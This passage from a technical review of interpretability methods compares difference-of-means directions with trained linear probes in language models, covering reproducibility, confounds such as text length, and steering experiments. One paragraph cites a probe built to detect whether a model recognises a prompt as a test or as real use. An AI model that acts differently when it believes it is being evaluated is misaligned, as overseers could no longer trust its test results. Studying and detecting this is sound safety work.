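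DiffMean agreed less with either trained probe. On the Twitter questions, its cosine similarity with the trained directions was mostly below 0.7, particularly in the middle and later layers, and the Spearman correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8. On the Reddit questions, the cosine similarity was about 0.5, and the Spearman correlation was about 0.6 from the middle layers on.

The Twitter result is at or somewhat below the benchmark. With diffMean at 0.80 and the trained probes between 0.85 and 0.90, the formulas predict a correlation of 0.76 to 0.87. The Reddit result is clearly lower than predicted. The trained probes scored 0.80 to 0.85 there, only slightly above diffMean, so the correlation should have been at least 0.86, even allowing for the unequal class sizes. With 484 test questions, the random error in a correlation of 0.6 is about 0.03, far too small to explain the gap.

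#### Too few training examples

The most likely explanation is the small Reddit training set. The benchmark assumes that the trained probe found the best direction, which is hard with 384 examples in 64 dimensions. If two probes miss the best direction in unrelated ways, the within-class correlation between their scores is the product of their correlations with the best direction's scores.

Suppose the best possible AUROC on Reddit is 0.88, diffMean reaches 0.80, and sampling error limits the trained probe to 0.83. The within-class correlation is then 0.72 × 0.81, or about 0.58, and the correlation over all the questions is about 0.69, which would account for most of the shortfall.

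This calculation probably overstates the effect, because both probes depend on the same estimated class means and so share some errors, which raises their agreement. If sample size is the main cause, retraining the Twitter probes on only 384 questions should lower their agreement with diffMean towards the Reddit level.

#### Unequal covariances

The activations for rhetorical and informational questions may also have different covariances. The log odds are then not a linear function of the activation, and logistic regression may not find Σ⁻¹δ even with unlimited data. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, using the covariance-corrected direction instead of logistic regression as the reference made little difference. But all their datasets were easy, with an AUROC above 0.95 on texts similar to the training texts. They expect a larger mismatch on harder datasets, and rhetorical questions are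 harder by that standard.

Computing the correlation separately for each class would help test this explanation. If the classes have the same covariance, the two correlations should be about equal.

#### Several kinds of rhetorical question

Yao and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that rhetorical questions are more varied than informational ones. For example, some rhetorical questions might be steps in a long argument and others one-line retorts. A trained probe partly cancels this variation within the class, but diffMean doesn't, so diffMean could put mostly one kind at the top of its ranking while a trained probe mixed the two.

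Their evidence is the Jaccard overlap between diffMean's rankings and the trained probes' rankings. It was about 0.25 for the top fifth of questions and about 0.5 for the bottom fifth, compared with 0.11 for unrelated rankings. This means the two top fifths shared about 40% of their questions, and the two bottom fifths shared about two-thirds. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.6, the overlap would be about 0.33 at either end. The probes therefore agreed less than expected about the most rhetorical questions and more about the most informational ones.

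On Reddit, the class sizes could explain much of this asymmetry. About 63% of the questions are rhetorical, so the top fifth can hold less than a third of the rhetorical questions, while the bottom fifth can hold more than half of the informational ones. If two probes separated the classes perfectly but ordered the questions within each class at random, their overlap would be 0.19 at the top and 0.37 at the bottom.

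The Twitter questions are better evidence, because only 47% of them are rhetorical. Those class sizes would slightly favour agreement at the top of the ranking, yet the probes still overlapped less there than at the bottom. This supports the idea that rhetorical questions are more varied, but it doesn't show that they fall into distinct kinds. Labelling the kinds and checking which ones each probe ranks highest would test that directly.

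### Nearly perpendicular directions

The lowest cosines come from *How Language Models Choose Sides*. Averaged over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute cosine similarities were:

| Pair of directions | Mean absolute cosine |
|---|---|
| DiffMean and logistic regression | 0.07 |
| DiffMean and Σ⁻¹δ | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression and Σ⁻¹δ | 0.30 |

DiffMean and the covariance-corrected direction are barely closer than two random directions, whose cosine similarity in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. The order of the three pairs was the same in two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

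These probes must be more closely related than one would expect from their low cosines. At their best layers, diffMean classified 81% of a balanced set of prompts correctly and logistic regression classified 92%, so both must have been right on at least 73% of the prompts. If logistic regression were the best possible probe and both used the same layer, the Gaussian benchmark would give a correlation of about 0.62 within classes and 0.81 over all prompts. These correlations are only a rough guide, since the best layers were different.

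The cosine can be this low because the activations vary much more in some directions than in others. By an inequality for covariance matrices, the cosine between δ and Σ⁻¹δ can be 0.02 only if the largest variance in any direction is thousands of times the smallest. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ puts very large weights on the directions with the least variance. Those weights dominate the cosine but affect the scores much less, because the activations vary so little in those directions.

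The paper describes the three directions as normals to the same separating hyperplane. A hyperplane has only one normal direction, apart from its sign, so three different directions must belong to different boundaries that classify many prompts the same way.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found a similar gap across a much larger set of probes. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation positive if the model then gave the right answer. They trained 150 logistic probes to predict this label, covering 25 tasks and two models, with three layers per model.

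For each probe w, they also computed Haufe and colleagues' pattern, Cw. The median cosine between the pattern and δ was 0.99 in both models, but between the pattern and the probe's weights it was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

If Cw points along δ, then w points along C⁻¹δ, which is the same direction as Σ⁻¹δ. The logistic probes were therefore close to the covariance-corrected direction that the Gaussian benchmark assumes, at least in the directions where the activations vary most. A correction for very uneven variances would produce their low cosines with δ, and these low cosines don't imply that the scores disagree.

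Training nearly guarantees the 0.99, however. When logistic regression with a weak penalty has converged, its predicted probabilities have almost the same covariance with each number in the activation as the labels do. This holds on the probes' own training data, which Mehrafarin and Konstas used to compute the patterns. The match therefore can't show how well the scores would agree on new examples.

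### Agreement on an easy distinction

The cosine between the diffMean and logistic directions can also be high. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 1,024 numbers per activation. The cosine averaged 0.85 over 28 layers, and each direction reached an AUROC of 1.00 at its best layer.

Nabi treats the agreement between two independently derived directions as evidence that a single direction separates the groups. But both methods used the same 400 examples, and the groups' texts differ in many ways, including word frequencies, which alone let a classifier reach an AUROC of 0.99. A logistic probe can therefore separate the groups without its direction moving far from δ to cancel nuisance variation.

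The cosine between the two directions also varied with depth, falling from about 0.99 in the first layer to about 0.73 near layer 15. Both directions still separated the groups almost perfectly there, and Nabi concludes that several directions can separate them equally well at that depth.

A medical study offers weaker evidence that different directions can have similar accuracy. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) divided Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to medical questions into three types: missing knowledge, broken reasoning, and "overthinking", where the model answered correctly in most of its other attempts. Liu reports that trained probes identified the type 51.2% of the time and mean-difference directions 51.5%, compared with 33.3% by chance.

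The mean-difference directions for the three types of failure had an average cosine of 0.82 with one another, while the averages for the probes' directions were between 0.23 and 0.54. The probes therefore distinguished more sharply between types of failure, while the mean differences mostly shared a contrast between correct and incorrect answers. But these cosines compare types of failure within each method, so they don't measure how close a mean-difference direction is to the corresponding probe. The equal accuracies are also doubtful evidence because, according to a figure caption, the 51.5% came from logistic regression on 50 principal components.

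### Checking whether two probes agree

DiffMean's scores agree exactly with those of the covariance-corrected direction when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, and with those of logistic regression when the penalty is strong enough to keep its direction at δ. The scores are also likely to agree closely when the trained probe has plenty of examples but its AUROC is only slightly higher than DiffMean's. If its AUROC is much higher, the two methods will probably rank examples differently.

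Checking takes very little work once both probes exist:

1. Score the same held-out examples with both probes, using the same layer and tokens.
2. Compute the Spearman correlation over all the examples, then within the positives and within the negatives.
3. Compare the top and bottom fifths of the two rankings, allowing for the class sizes.
4. Read some of the examples that one probe ranks near the top and the other doesn't.

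The examples have to be held out because covariance estimates can be very misleading when there are fewer examples than dimensions. On the training data, Ying and colleagues' estimates of the best possible separation ranged from 22 to more than 2,700 standard deviations. Even 22 would mean essentially perfect classification, so much of that separation probably came from fitting the sample. With such a number, the Gaussian benchmark would predict almost no within-class agreement with diffMean, whatever the true agreement was. Correlating the held-out scores directly avoids estimating the covariance.

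If the two probes' scores correlate strongly overall but weakly within each class, both probes may classify well but rank the positive examples differently. A low correlation within only one class suggests that the classes vary in different ways. These comparisons are noisy on small test sets. With 100 examples in a class, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.08.

If the correlation is low even though the AUROCs are close, the trained probe may have had too few examples. Retraining it on more data, or with a stronger penalty, should then bring its scores closer to diffMean's. If it doesn't, the examples from step 4 are the most likely to show why. For instance, the positive class may contain several different things.

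## Would other examples of the concept give the same direction?

Two large enough samples of the same kind of text give nearly the same diffMean direction. Different datasets for the same concept often give quite different directions, even when each direction separates the other dataset's classes fairly well. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't remove this difference, because each dataset's classes also differ in ways unrelated to the concept.

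### Sampling error

Suppose a researcher draws m examples per class at random, and both classes have the within-class covariance Σ. Each class mean then misses the true mean by a random error with covariance Σ/m. The two errors are independent, so the computed direction δ̂ has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\delta - \delta\rVert^2 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{m}$$

where tr(Σ), the trace of Σ, is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activation.

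Nobody knows the true δ, so this error can't be measured directly. Split-half agreement is the usual substitute. The researcher divides the examples into two halves, computes a direction from each, and takes the cosine similarity between them. The errors in the two halves are unrelated, so the dot product of the two directions is ‖δ‖² on average. But each error makes its own direction longer, which lowers the cosine:

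$$\text{agreement} \approx \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{m\lVert\delta\rVert^2}}$$

Here m is the number of examples per class in each half. The cosine between one half's direction and the true δ is about the square root of the agreement.

For example, suppose an activation has 4,096 uncorrelated numbers with a variance of 1 each, so that tr(Σ) = 4096, and that ‖δ‖² = 64:

| Examples per class in each half | Split-half agreement | Cosine with the true δ |
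|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1,152 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Wu and colleagues had 72 examples per class for each concept, so the first row is a realistic sample size.

A direction this noisy can still classify very well. In the example, the classes are 8 standard deviations apart along the true δ. A direction from 72 examples per class still separates them by about 4.8 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC above 0.999. Two researchers with separate samples of this size could both report near-perfect probes even though the cosine between their directions is only 0.36.

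Matched pairs reduce the error. If the two activations in each pair have a correlation of 0.9, the expected squared error falls to a tenth, the same reduction as collecting ten times as many unpaired examples.

A direction can look more reliable than it is when its stability is measured without changing the concept examples. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) studies directions that separate a fixed set of concept examples from N random examples of other things. It shows that the variance due to the random examples falls roughly as 1/N, whether the direction comes from logistic regression, hinge loss or a difference of means. But the analysis doesn't measure the variance due to the concept examples, which are often scarce. One widely used image dataset has about 50 per concept on average. With 50 positives and unlimited negatives, the directions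 in the example above would agree almost perfectly if the positives stayed the same, but their agreement would be about 0.44 with a new set of 50 positives.

Bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the existing examples, have a similar problem. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compared directions from 200 such samples with the direction from all the data. The average cosine was 0.74 to 0.80 in the early layers and above 0.80 in the later ones, which the paper counts as stable. Every bootstrap sample reuses the same examples, so these cosines aren't comparable to split-half agreement. For a diffMean direction with noise spread over many dimensions, the bootstrap cosine would be about 0.71 even if the two classes had identical true means. Under the same assumption, a bootstrap cosine of 0.80 would correspond to a cosine of only 0.44 between directions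 from two independent full-size samples.

### Sentiment in three languages

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured split-half agreement for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages by native writers, one message pleased and the other annoyed about the same topic. The pairs covered 25 topics. Said and colleagues used ten topics to choose a layer, then repeatedly split the other fifteen into groups of seven and eight, so each direction came from about 30 pairs. They also trained a logistic regression at the same layer to predict sentiment. These are the ranges over four models, using the last token:

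| Language | Split-half agreement | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 | 0.63–0.74 |

The classifiers were above chance (0.50) in every case, so sentiment can be predicted even at a layer where the diffMean direction is barely reproducible. However, accuracy and agreement fell together. A weaker sentiment signal in Yoruba would explain both drops, since a shorter δ is harder to estimate from 30 pairs.

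According to the formula, agreement divided by one minus agreement is proportional to the sample size, so raising the lowest Yoruba result from 0.10 to 0.80 would take about 36 times as much data. This estimate is very uncertain because the 95% interval for that result runs from −0.10 to 0.30. Nine times as much data might be enough, or there might be no consistent direction to find.

The order of the languages seems reliable for these texts. Said and colleagues redrew the division of topics 20 times, and English was ahead of Hausa and Hausa ahead of Yoruba in all 77 cases where every language had a usable layer, though these repeats reused the same 100 pairs. The cause of the order is unclear. The models split Yoruba words into more tokens than English words (2.6 to 2.9 per word, against 1.1), but they probably also saw much less Yoruba in training, and three languages are too few to tell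 such explanations apart.

The same study compared diffMean with the weights of logistic probes trained on each half. DiffMean was more reproducible in all 23 comparisons across models, languages and ways of pooling tokens. For English in the smallest Gemma 4 model, for example, the agreement between halves was 0.858 for diffMean and 0.516 for logistic regression. Trained probes are expected to be less reproducible when they have only 30 pairs to learn from.

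The size of the gap is less informative, because Said and colleagues chose the layers where diffMean had the highest agreement and used one fixed penalty for logistic regression. A stronger penalty would probably have made the logistic regression weights more stable. Cosine similarity can also exaggerate the instability of trained probes. Comparing the two halves' scores on held-out messages would show how much of the difference matters in practice.

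### A stable direction for sentence length

The highest agreement that Said and colleagues mention is 0.943, for Yoruba at layer 2 of the AfroLlama model with mean pooling. The direction there almost entirely reflected sentence length.

They found this by computing a second direction for length. They averaged the two messages in each pair, which removes most of the sentiment, and subtracted the mean for short pairs from the mean for long pairs. The absolute cosine between this length direction and the supposed sentiment direction was 0.997. Split-half agreement can't reveal such a problem, because if annoyed messages tend to be longer than pleased ones, they will tend to be longer in both halves.

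One possible cause is the special token that marks the start of a text. In many Llama models, its activation is far larger than those of ordinary tokens. The study included special tokens when averaging. In a text of T tokens, the start token gets a weight of 1/T, so the average could depend mostly on the text's length.

Said and colleagues excluded any layer where the overlap with length was 0.15 or more. No layer passed for this combination of model, language and pooling, so there were 23 comparisons with logistic regression instead of 24. The limit is somewhat arbitrary. Moving it between 0.10 and 0.25 changed which layer was chosen, or whether any layer passed, in 8 of the 24 combinations.

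### Directions from Twitter and Reddit

Yao and colleagues tested a larger change. They computed a direction for rhetorical questions from one of their two datasets and applied it to the other. The Twitter examples consist of a question and the tweet before it, and average 39 tokens. The Reddit examples are whole paragraphs containing a question, and average 59 tokens.

The directions transferred fairly well, with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other dataset. But the cosine between the Twitter and Reddit directions was typically only 0.2 to 0.4. When both directions ranked the same questions, the Jaccard overlap between their top fifths was often below 0.2, so the top fifths shared less than a third of their questions. The overlap between the bottom fifths was 0.3 to 0.4.

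Yao and colleagues read the Reddit paragraphs that each diffMean direction ranked highest in one layer of Qwen3-32B. The Reddit direction gave high scores to long arguments in which rhetorical questions introduce the next step. Its top example is a paragraph on human self-importance that contains the questions "Who but us cares?" and then "But what does it accomplish?" The Twitter direction gave high scores to short, self-contained questions. Its top example is a paragraph of legal advice that ends with a joking question. In the second, which the dataset labels as non-rhetorical, the writer wants to know why someone is asking for visitation rights. The third is a surprised "Wait, what?" about the height of mountains in Estonia.

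The paragraphs also differ in length. The top 1% averaged 188.8 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126.4 for the Twitter direction, and the top 3% averaged 150.9 and 116.4. Yao and colleagues take this as support for a contrast between extended argument and local cues. But the top 1% is at most ten paragraphs, so its exact averages mean little. For both directions, the top-scoring paragraphs were on average at least twice as long as the average Reddit example. Length, or something correlated with it, may therefore raise the score along both directions and could explain part of the transfer.

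### One rhetorical direction or several?

Yao and colleagues conclude that the models represent rhetorical questions along several directions rather than a single shared one. A low cosine between the directions from two datasets could also come from noise or other differences between the datasets.

#### Noise

If two samples had the same true δ, the expected cosine between their directions would depend on how reliable each one is. Said and colleagues estimate it from the split-half agreements r₁ and r₂:

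$$\text{expected cosine} = \sqrt{g(r_1)\,g(r_2)}, \qquad g(r) = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The function g, known as the Spearman–Brown correction, converts the agreement between halves into the agreement expected between two full-sized samples.

Yao and colleagues don't report split-half agreement, but their AUROCs limit how noisy the directions can be, because errors in a direction also blur the scores it gives to new examples. Let p be the number of dimensions, n₊ and n₋ the class sizes, and d′ the separation between the classes on held-out examples, in standard deviations. For classes with equal covariance, the agreement between two full-sized samples should then be at least roughly

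$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1}{d'}\sqrt{p\left(\dfrac{1}{n_{+}} + \dfrac{1}{n_{-}}\right)}}$$

The limit exists because a given amount of noise blurs the scores least when it is spread evenly over all p dimensions. With 64 dimensions and an AUROC of 0.8, the formula gives at least 0.59 for the Reddit direction and 0.81 for the Twitter direction. If both directions were estimates of the same δ, their cosine should be at least about 0.69. The observed cosines of 0.2 to 0.4 are much lower, so sampling error is unlikely to be the main reason the directions differ.

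#### Separate principal components

Yao and colleagues used a different set of 64 principal components for each dataset. If the Twitter components captured part of a shared direction that the Reddit components missed, only the Reddit direction would lack that part, and the cosine between the two directions would fall. The reduction hardly affected the AUROC, but it could still have changed the direction. Computing both directions from the full activations would remove this doubt and require very little extra computation.

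#### Other differences between the classes

The hardest alternative to rule out is that the model has one rhetorical direction, but each dataset adds something else to it. Suppose both directions contained the same rhetorical part, and each also had a part of its own that was 1.5 times as long. If these three parts were all perpendicular to one another, the cosine between the two directions would be about 0.31, which is within the range that Yao and colleagues found.

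Changing the source of the texts can change the direction even when the topics and the emotion stay the same. Said and colleagues compared directions from native Hausa and Yoruba messages with directions from English messages machine-translated into those languages. The median cosine was 0.40. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the cosine was below the value expected from noise alone, and in seven of them the shortfall was unlikely to be due to chance. For Hausa in one Gemma model, the expected cosine was 0.82 and the observed one was 0.58.

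Even the wording of the prompt can change the direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) computed mean differences for the same behaviours using seven types of prompt. The directions were distinct but worked about equally well for steering.

Yao and colleagues have good evidence that their two datasets give different directions, which emphasise different kinds of text, but not strong evidence that the models lack a shared rhetorical direction. A better test would be to label two kinds of rhetorical question in both datasets, such as steps in a long argument and one-line retorts, and compute a direction for each kind in each dataset, using informational questions of similar length as negatives. If directions for the same kind of question were more similar across Twitter and Reddit than directions for different kinds were within each site,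 Yao and colleagues would probably be right that the models lack a shared direction. The opposite result would suggest that the difference they found is an artefact of the datasets.

### Examples that cancel a confound

A researcher who suspects a confound can sometimes choose examples that cancel it. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes did better on other datasets when the training set also contained the opposite of each statement. Adding negated statements about cities helped mainly with other negated statements, such as claims about what a Spanish word does not mean. Adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to those of the form "x is larger than y" also helped, even though most of the test statements did not compare numbers.

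Their explanation is that the opposites cancel features that, like text probability, go with truth in one set of statements and with falsehood in the other. Call the truth part of the direction t, and call the part due to such a feature u. The two datasets then give the directions t + u and t − u, which average to t. If t and u are perpendicular, the cosine between the two directions is

$$\frac{\lVert t\rVert^2 - \lVert u\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2}$$

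This matches what they saw in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the true-false directions for the city statements and for their negations were opposite, as they would be if u were much longer than t. The two directions became perpendicular in deeper layers and lined up in still deeper ones. The "larger" and "smaller" statements had opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but shared one in the 70-billion-parameter model. Two sets of examples can therefore give the same direction in one model or layer and opposite directions in another.

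Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on the suspected confound, text probability, using texts unrelated to truth that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes were accurate on statements about Spanish words, where truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. A truth probe that does well on both kinds of dataset must be using more than text probability.

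### Changes of style, specialty and corpus

Different datasets usually differ in several ways at once. Mishra and colleagues tried to separate three of these with their medical questions. They trained logistic probes on textbook-style rewrites of questions from MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, and measured how far the AUROC fell when they changed one thing:

| Change | Test questions | Mean drop in AUROC |
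|---|---|---|
| Specialty | MedQA questions from other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Style | MedQA questions in three other styles | 0.095 |
| Corpus | MMLU-medical, another set of exam questions | 0.12 |
| Corpus | MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

They report a diffMean result only for the change of style, where the drop was slightly smaller, at 0.075.

On MedMCQA, the probes' average AUROC dropped to 0.56, barely above chance. Mishra and colleagues suspect the drop comes from how the dataset's wrong answers were written. They ruled out question format as the cause by having a language model turn 100 short MedMCQA questions into longer patient stories like those in MedQA, without changing the answers. The AUROC stayed at 0.56. When the model rewrote the answers as well, the AUROC rose to 0.73.

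Those results suggest that the probes relied partly on traces of the rewriting. The language model tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, so a classifier that used only word count had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA texts, compared with 0.52 on the original MedMCQA texts. Mishra and colleagues therefore retrained and retested their probes on the original MedQA answers, where word count was also nearly useless. The probes' average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.78 on the textbook rewrites.

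They conclude that the probes detect more than length, and the 0.65 supports this. Their claim that none of their comparisons depends on the length difference is doubtful for the comparisons between corpora, because they trained the probes on rewritten answers and the MedMCQA answers kept their original wording. The probes average 0.65 on MMLU-medical, the same as on original MedQA answers. Losing the traces of rewriting could therefore account for all of the apparent corpus effect on MMLU-medical and more than half of the effect on MedMCQA.

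### Checking a new direction

#### Splitting by topic

When measuring split-half agreement, the researcher has to keep related examples in the same half. Suppose there are 15 topics with four matched pairs each, δ has a squared length of 1, and the differences within pairs have a total variance of 20, half of it between topics and half between pairs on the same topic. Splitting by topic gives an agreement of about 0.38. Putting two pairs from every topic in each half raises it to about 0.83, because both halves then share the peculiarities of the same 15 topics. The lower number better indicates how similar the direction would be if it were computed from new topics.

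#### Holding out a dataset

With three or more datasets for a concept, a researcher can compute the direction from all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. The researcher also has to choose the layer without using the left-out dataset. The worst result matters as much as the average, since an AUROC well below 0.5 means the direction is reversed on that dataset, probably because of a confound like those that Marks and Tegmark cancelled. A good result is convincing only if the datasets don't share a confound.

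#### Length and word baselines

A probe should also beat simple classifiers that don't use the activations. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a mean-difference probe to tell whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from real use. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions with similar statistics. Length and special characters therefore explain little of the result on their own.

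A classifier based on word frequencies is a harder baseline to beat, and on Wu and colleagues' data it performed almost as well as diffMean. If a probe loses to this baseline, it may be detecting only words, and the dataset can't be used to rule that out. Collecting examples with similar length and vocabulary across the classes would address this.

#### Shuffling the labels

Repeating the whole procedure with random labels shows how high the AUROC can get by chance, including through the choice of layer. When Mishra and colleagues did this, the AUROC averaged 0.49 over all layers, but at the best layer for each model and style it was usually between 0.50 and 0.60, and once reached 0.62. Researchers should compare a real probe at its best layer with these higher numbers. For matched pairs, they should randomly swap the labels within pairs to preserve the pairing.

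Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal confounds such as text length, because it breaks the labels' link to text length as well as to the concept. Mishra and colleagues' probes passed this test on the same rewritten texts where word count alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of up to 0.77.

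## Does the model use the direction?

The model often uses the direction, at least on average. Adding a diffMean direction to a model's activations usually moves the output towards the concept, and in two direct comparisons it did so more than adding a trained probe's direction. But the effect can be small, it reverses on some texts, and a probe's AUROC predicts it poorly.

### Readable but unused

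A probe shows that a concept is present in the activations, but the later layers have their own weights and may respond to something else. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a model writes a yes-or-no concept y in two places, so that the activation is (y, y). A probe that reads only the first number predicts y perfectly, but if the later layers read only the second, changing the first has no effect on the output.

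Steering tests for use by adding a multiple a of the direction, and ablation by removing the activation's component along it:

$$h \;\to\; h + a\,\delta \qquad\qquad h \;\to\; h - \frac{\delta \cdot h}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,\delta$$

If the model uses the direction, steering should push the output towards the concept, and ablation should make the model worse at tasks that depend on the concept. Neither effect proves that the model uses the direction. A large push can take the activations outside the range the model normally produces. Jiang also cites earlier work in which an intervention changed the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

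### Making false statements look true

Marks and Tegmark ran the best-known experiment on diffMean steering in 2023, using LLaMA-2 models that are now several generations old. They first looked for which activations affect a model's judgement of whether a statement is true. They ran the model on a prompt ending with a true statement about Toronto, saved the activations, and inserted them one at a time into a run where "Chicago" replaced "Toronto" and made the statement false. Three groups of activations changed the verdict: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those just before the answer. They steered the second group, which seemed to summarise the whole statement.

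They computed directions from one kind of statement, such as those about cities, and tested them on another, statements about the meaning of Spanish words. The prompt gave two labelled examples, then a new statement, and then asked whether it was true. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. The normalised indirect effect of making false statements look true is

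$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. If D were −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raised D for the false ones to 0.4, the effect would be 0.75.

| Statements used for the direction | 13B, diffMean | 13B, logistic | 70B, diffMean | 70B, logistic |
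|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, diffMean had a far larger effect than logistic regression, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two had nearly equal effects on city statements. In the opposite test for that model, making true statements look false, logistic regression had the larger effect (0.99 against 0.89 for diffMean).

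The comparison gives the logistic direction a weaker push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by that probe's own reading, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For diffMean this step is δ itself. For a probe with weights w it is

$$\theta = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad \lVert\theta\rVert = \lVert\delta\rVert\,\cos(w, \delta)$$

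If the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, the logistic step is half as long as the diffMean step. Some of diffMean's lead at 13 billion parameters could therefore come from its longer step. Trying several step lengths for each direction would show how much.

The last row of the table casts doubt on the claim that these directions represent truth. That diffMean direction came from texts with likely or unlikely endings, which made no factual claims. It made false statements look true about as well as most of the truth directions did, and in the larger model it did better than the direction from city statements. The paper suggests that the test is responsible, because truth and text probability are so closely correlated among the Spanish statements that a push towards "probable" looks like a push towards "true". It still lists the result as unexplained. Negated Spanish statements would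 make a better test, since their truth and text probability have a correlation of −0.89.

Better detection didn't guarantee better steering, even within one method. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on Spanish statements, but in the smaller model it reduced diffMean's steering effect from 0.71 to 0.26.

### Why δ is the safest direction to add

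In a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, Belrose offered a mathematical explanation for the success of diffMean steering. Suppose the later layers read the concept from an activation h through a linear readout that the researcher doesn't know:

$$\eta(h) = \beta \cdot h + \alpha$$

The readout may track something slightly different from the researcher's labels, such as what people commonly believe instead of what is true. The theorems assume only that η predicts the labels better than giving every example the same score, whatever that score is. They cover convex losses that fall as the score moves towards the correct label, including logistic and hinge loss.

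The first theorem says that β · δ must be positive. The proof supposes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

1. If β · δ ≤ 0, the positive examples' average score is no higher than the negative examples' average score.
2. Replace each example's score with the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, this can't raise the expected loss.
3. Now replace both class averages with the overall average. This raises the positives' score or leaves it alone, and lowers the negatives' score or leaves it alone, so again the loss can't rise.
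4. Every example now has the same score, and the loss is no higher than η's. So η doesn't beat the best constant, which contradicts the assumption.

Adding aδ to an activation changes the readout by a(β · δ), so a positive a moves the readout towards the concept whatever β is.

The second theorem is the converse. If β · δ is positive, some rescaling of β, with a suitable intercept, has a lower loss than every constant prediction. For logistic loss, this follows because the first step of gradient descent from zero weights goes along δ, so moving the weights slightly from zero along any β that has a positive dot product with δ lowers the loss.

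Together, these results single out δ. If a direction u doesn't point along δ, some β has a positive dot product with δ but a negative one with u. By the second theorem, a model could be using that β, and adding u would then push its readout the wrong way. By the third theorem, δ/‖δ‖ has the best worst case among all directions of length one.

In the six-point example, δ is (2, 0) and the SVM direction is (1, −1). Suppose the model reads truth with β = (1, 3), a poor readout that also responds strongly to the nuisance feature. Adding δ raises the readout by 2, but adding the SVM direction lowers it by 2, even though that direction separates the points perfectly.

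The guarantee covers only the sign of the change. The effect can be close to zero, because β can be almost perpendicular to δ. If the researcher knew β, pushing along it would be most efficient. The theorems also use the true δ, and a direction estimated from a few dozen examples can be far from it. Finally, they assume that a single linear readout works for every text, which is doubtful for a stack of layers with attention and other non-linear steps.

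### Steering towards 500 concepts

Wu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2025. For each concept, they steered a Gemma model while it answered ten everyday instructions. A language model then gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0. For each concept and method, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

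| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Trained probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

DiffMean's mean steering score was more than twice the trained probe's, although their AUROCs for detection were nearly equal. Both scores were far below that of prompting, or asking the model to include the concept. DiffMean steered much better from the earlier of the two layers in each model. With every method, stronger steering made the model follow its instructions less well.

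The range of steering strengths may have put the trained probe at a disadvantage, which could account for some of the gap. Wu and colleagues multiplied each strength by the direction's highest score for any example in the detection data. A trained probe tends to cancel the directions in which activations vary most, so its highest score is probably lower, and the same 14 settings would then change the activations less.

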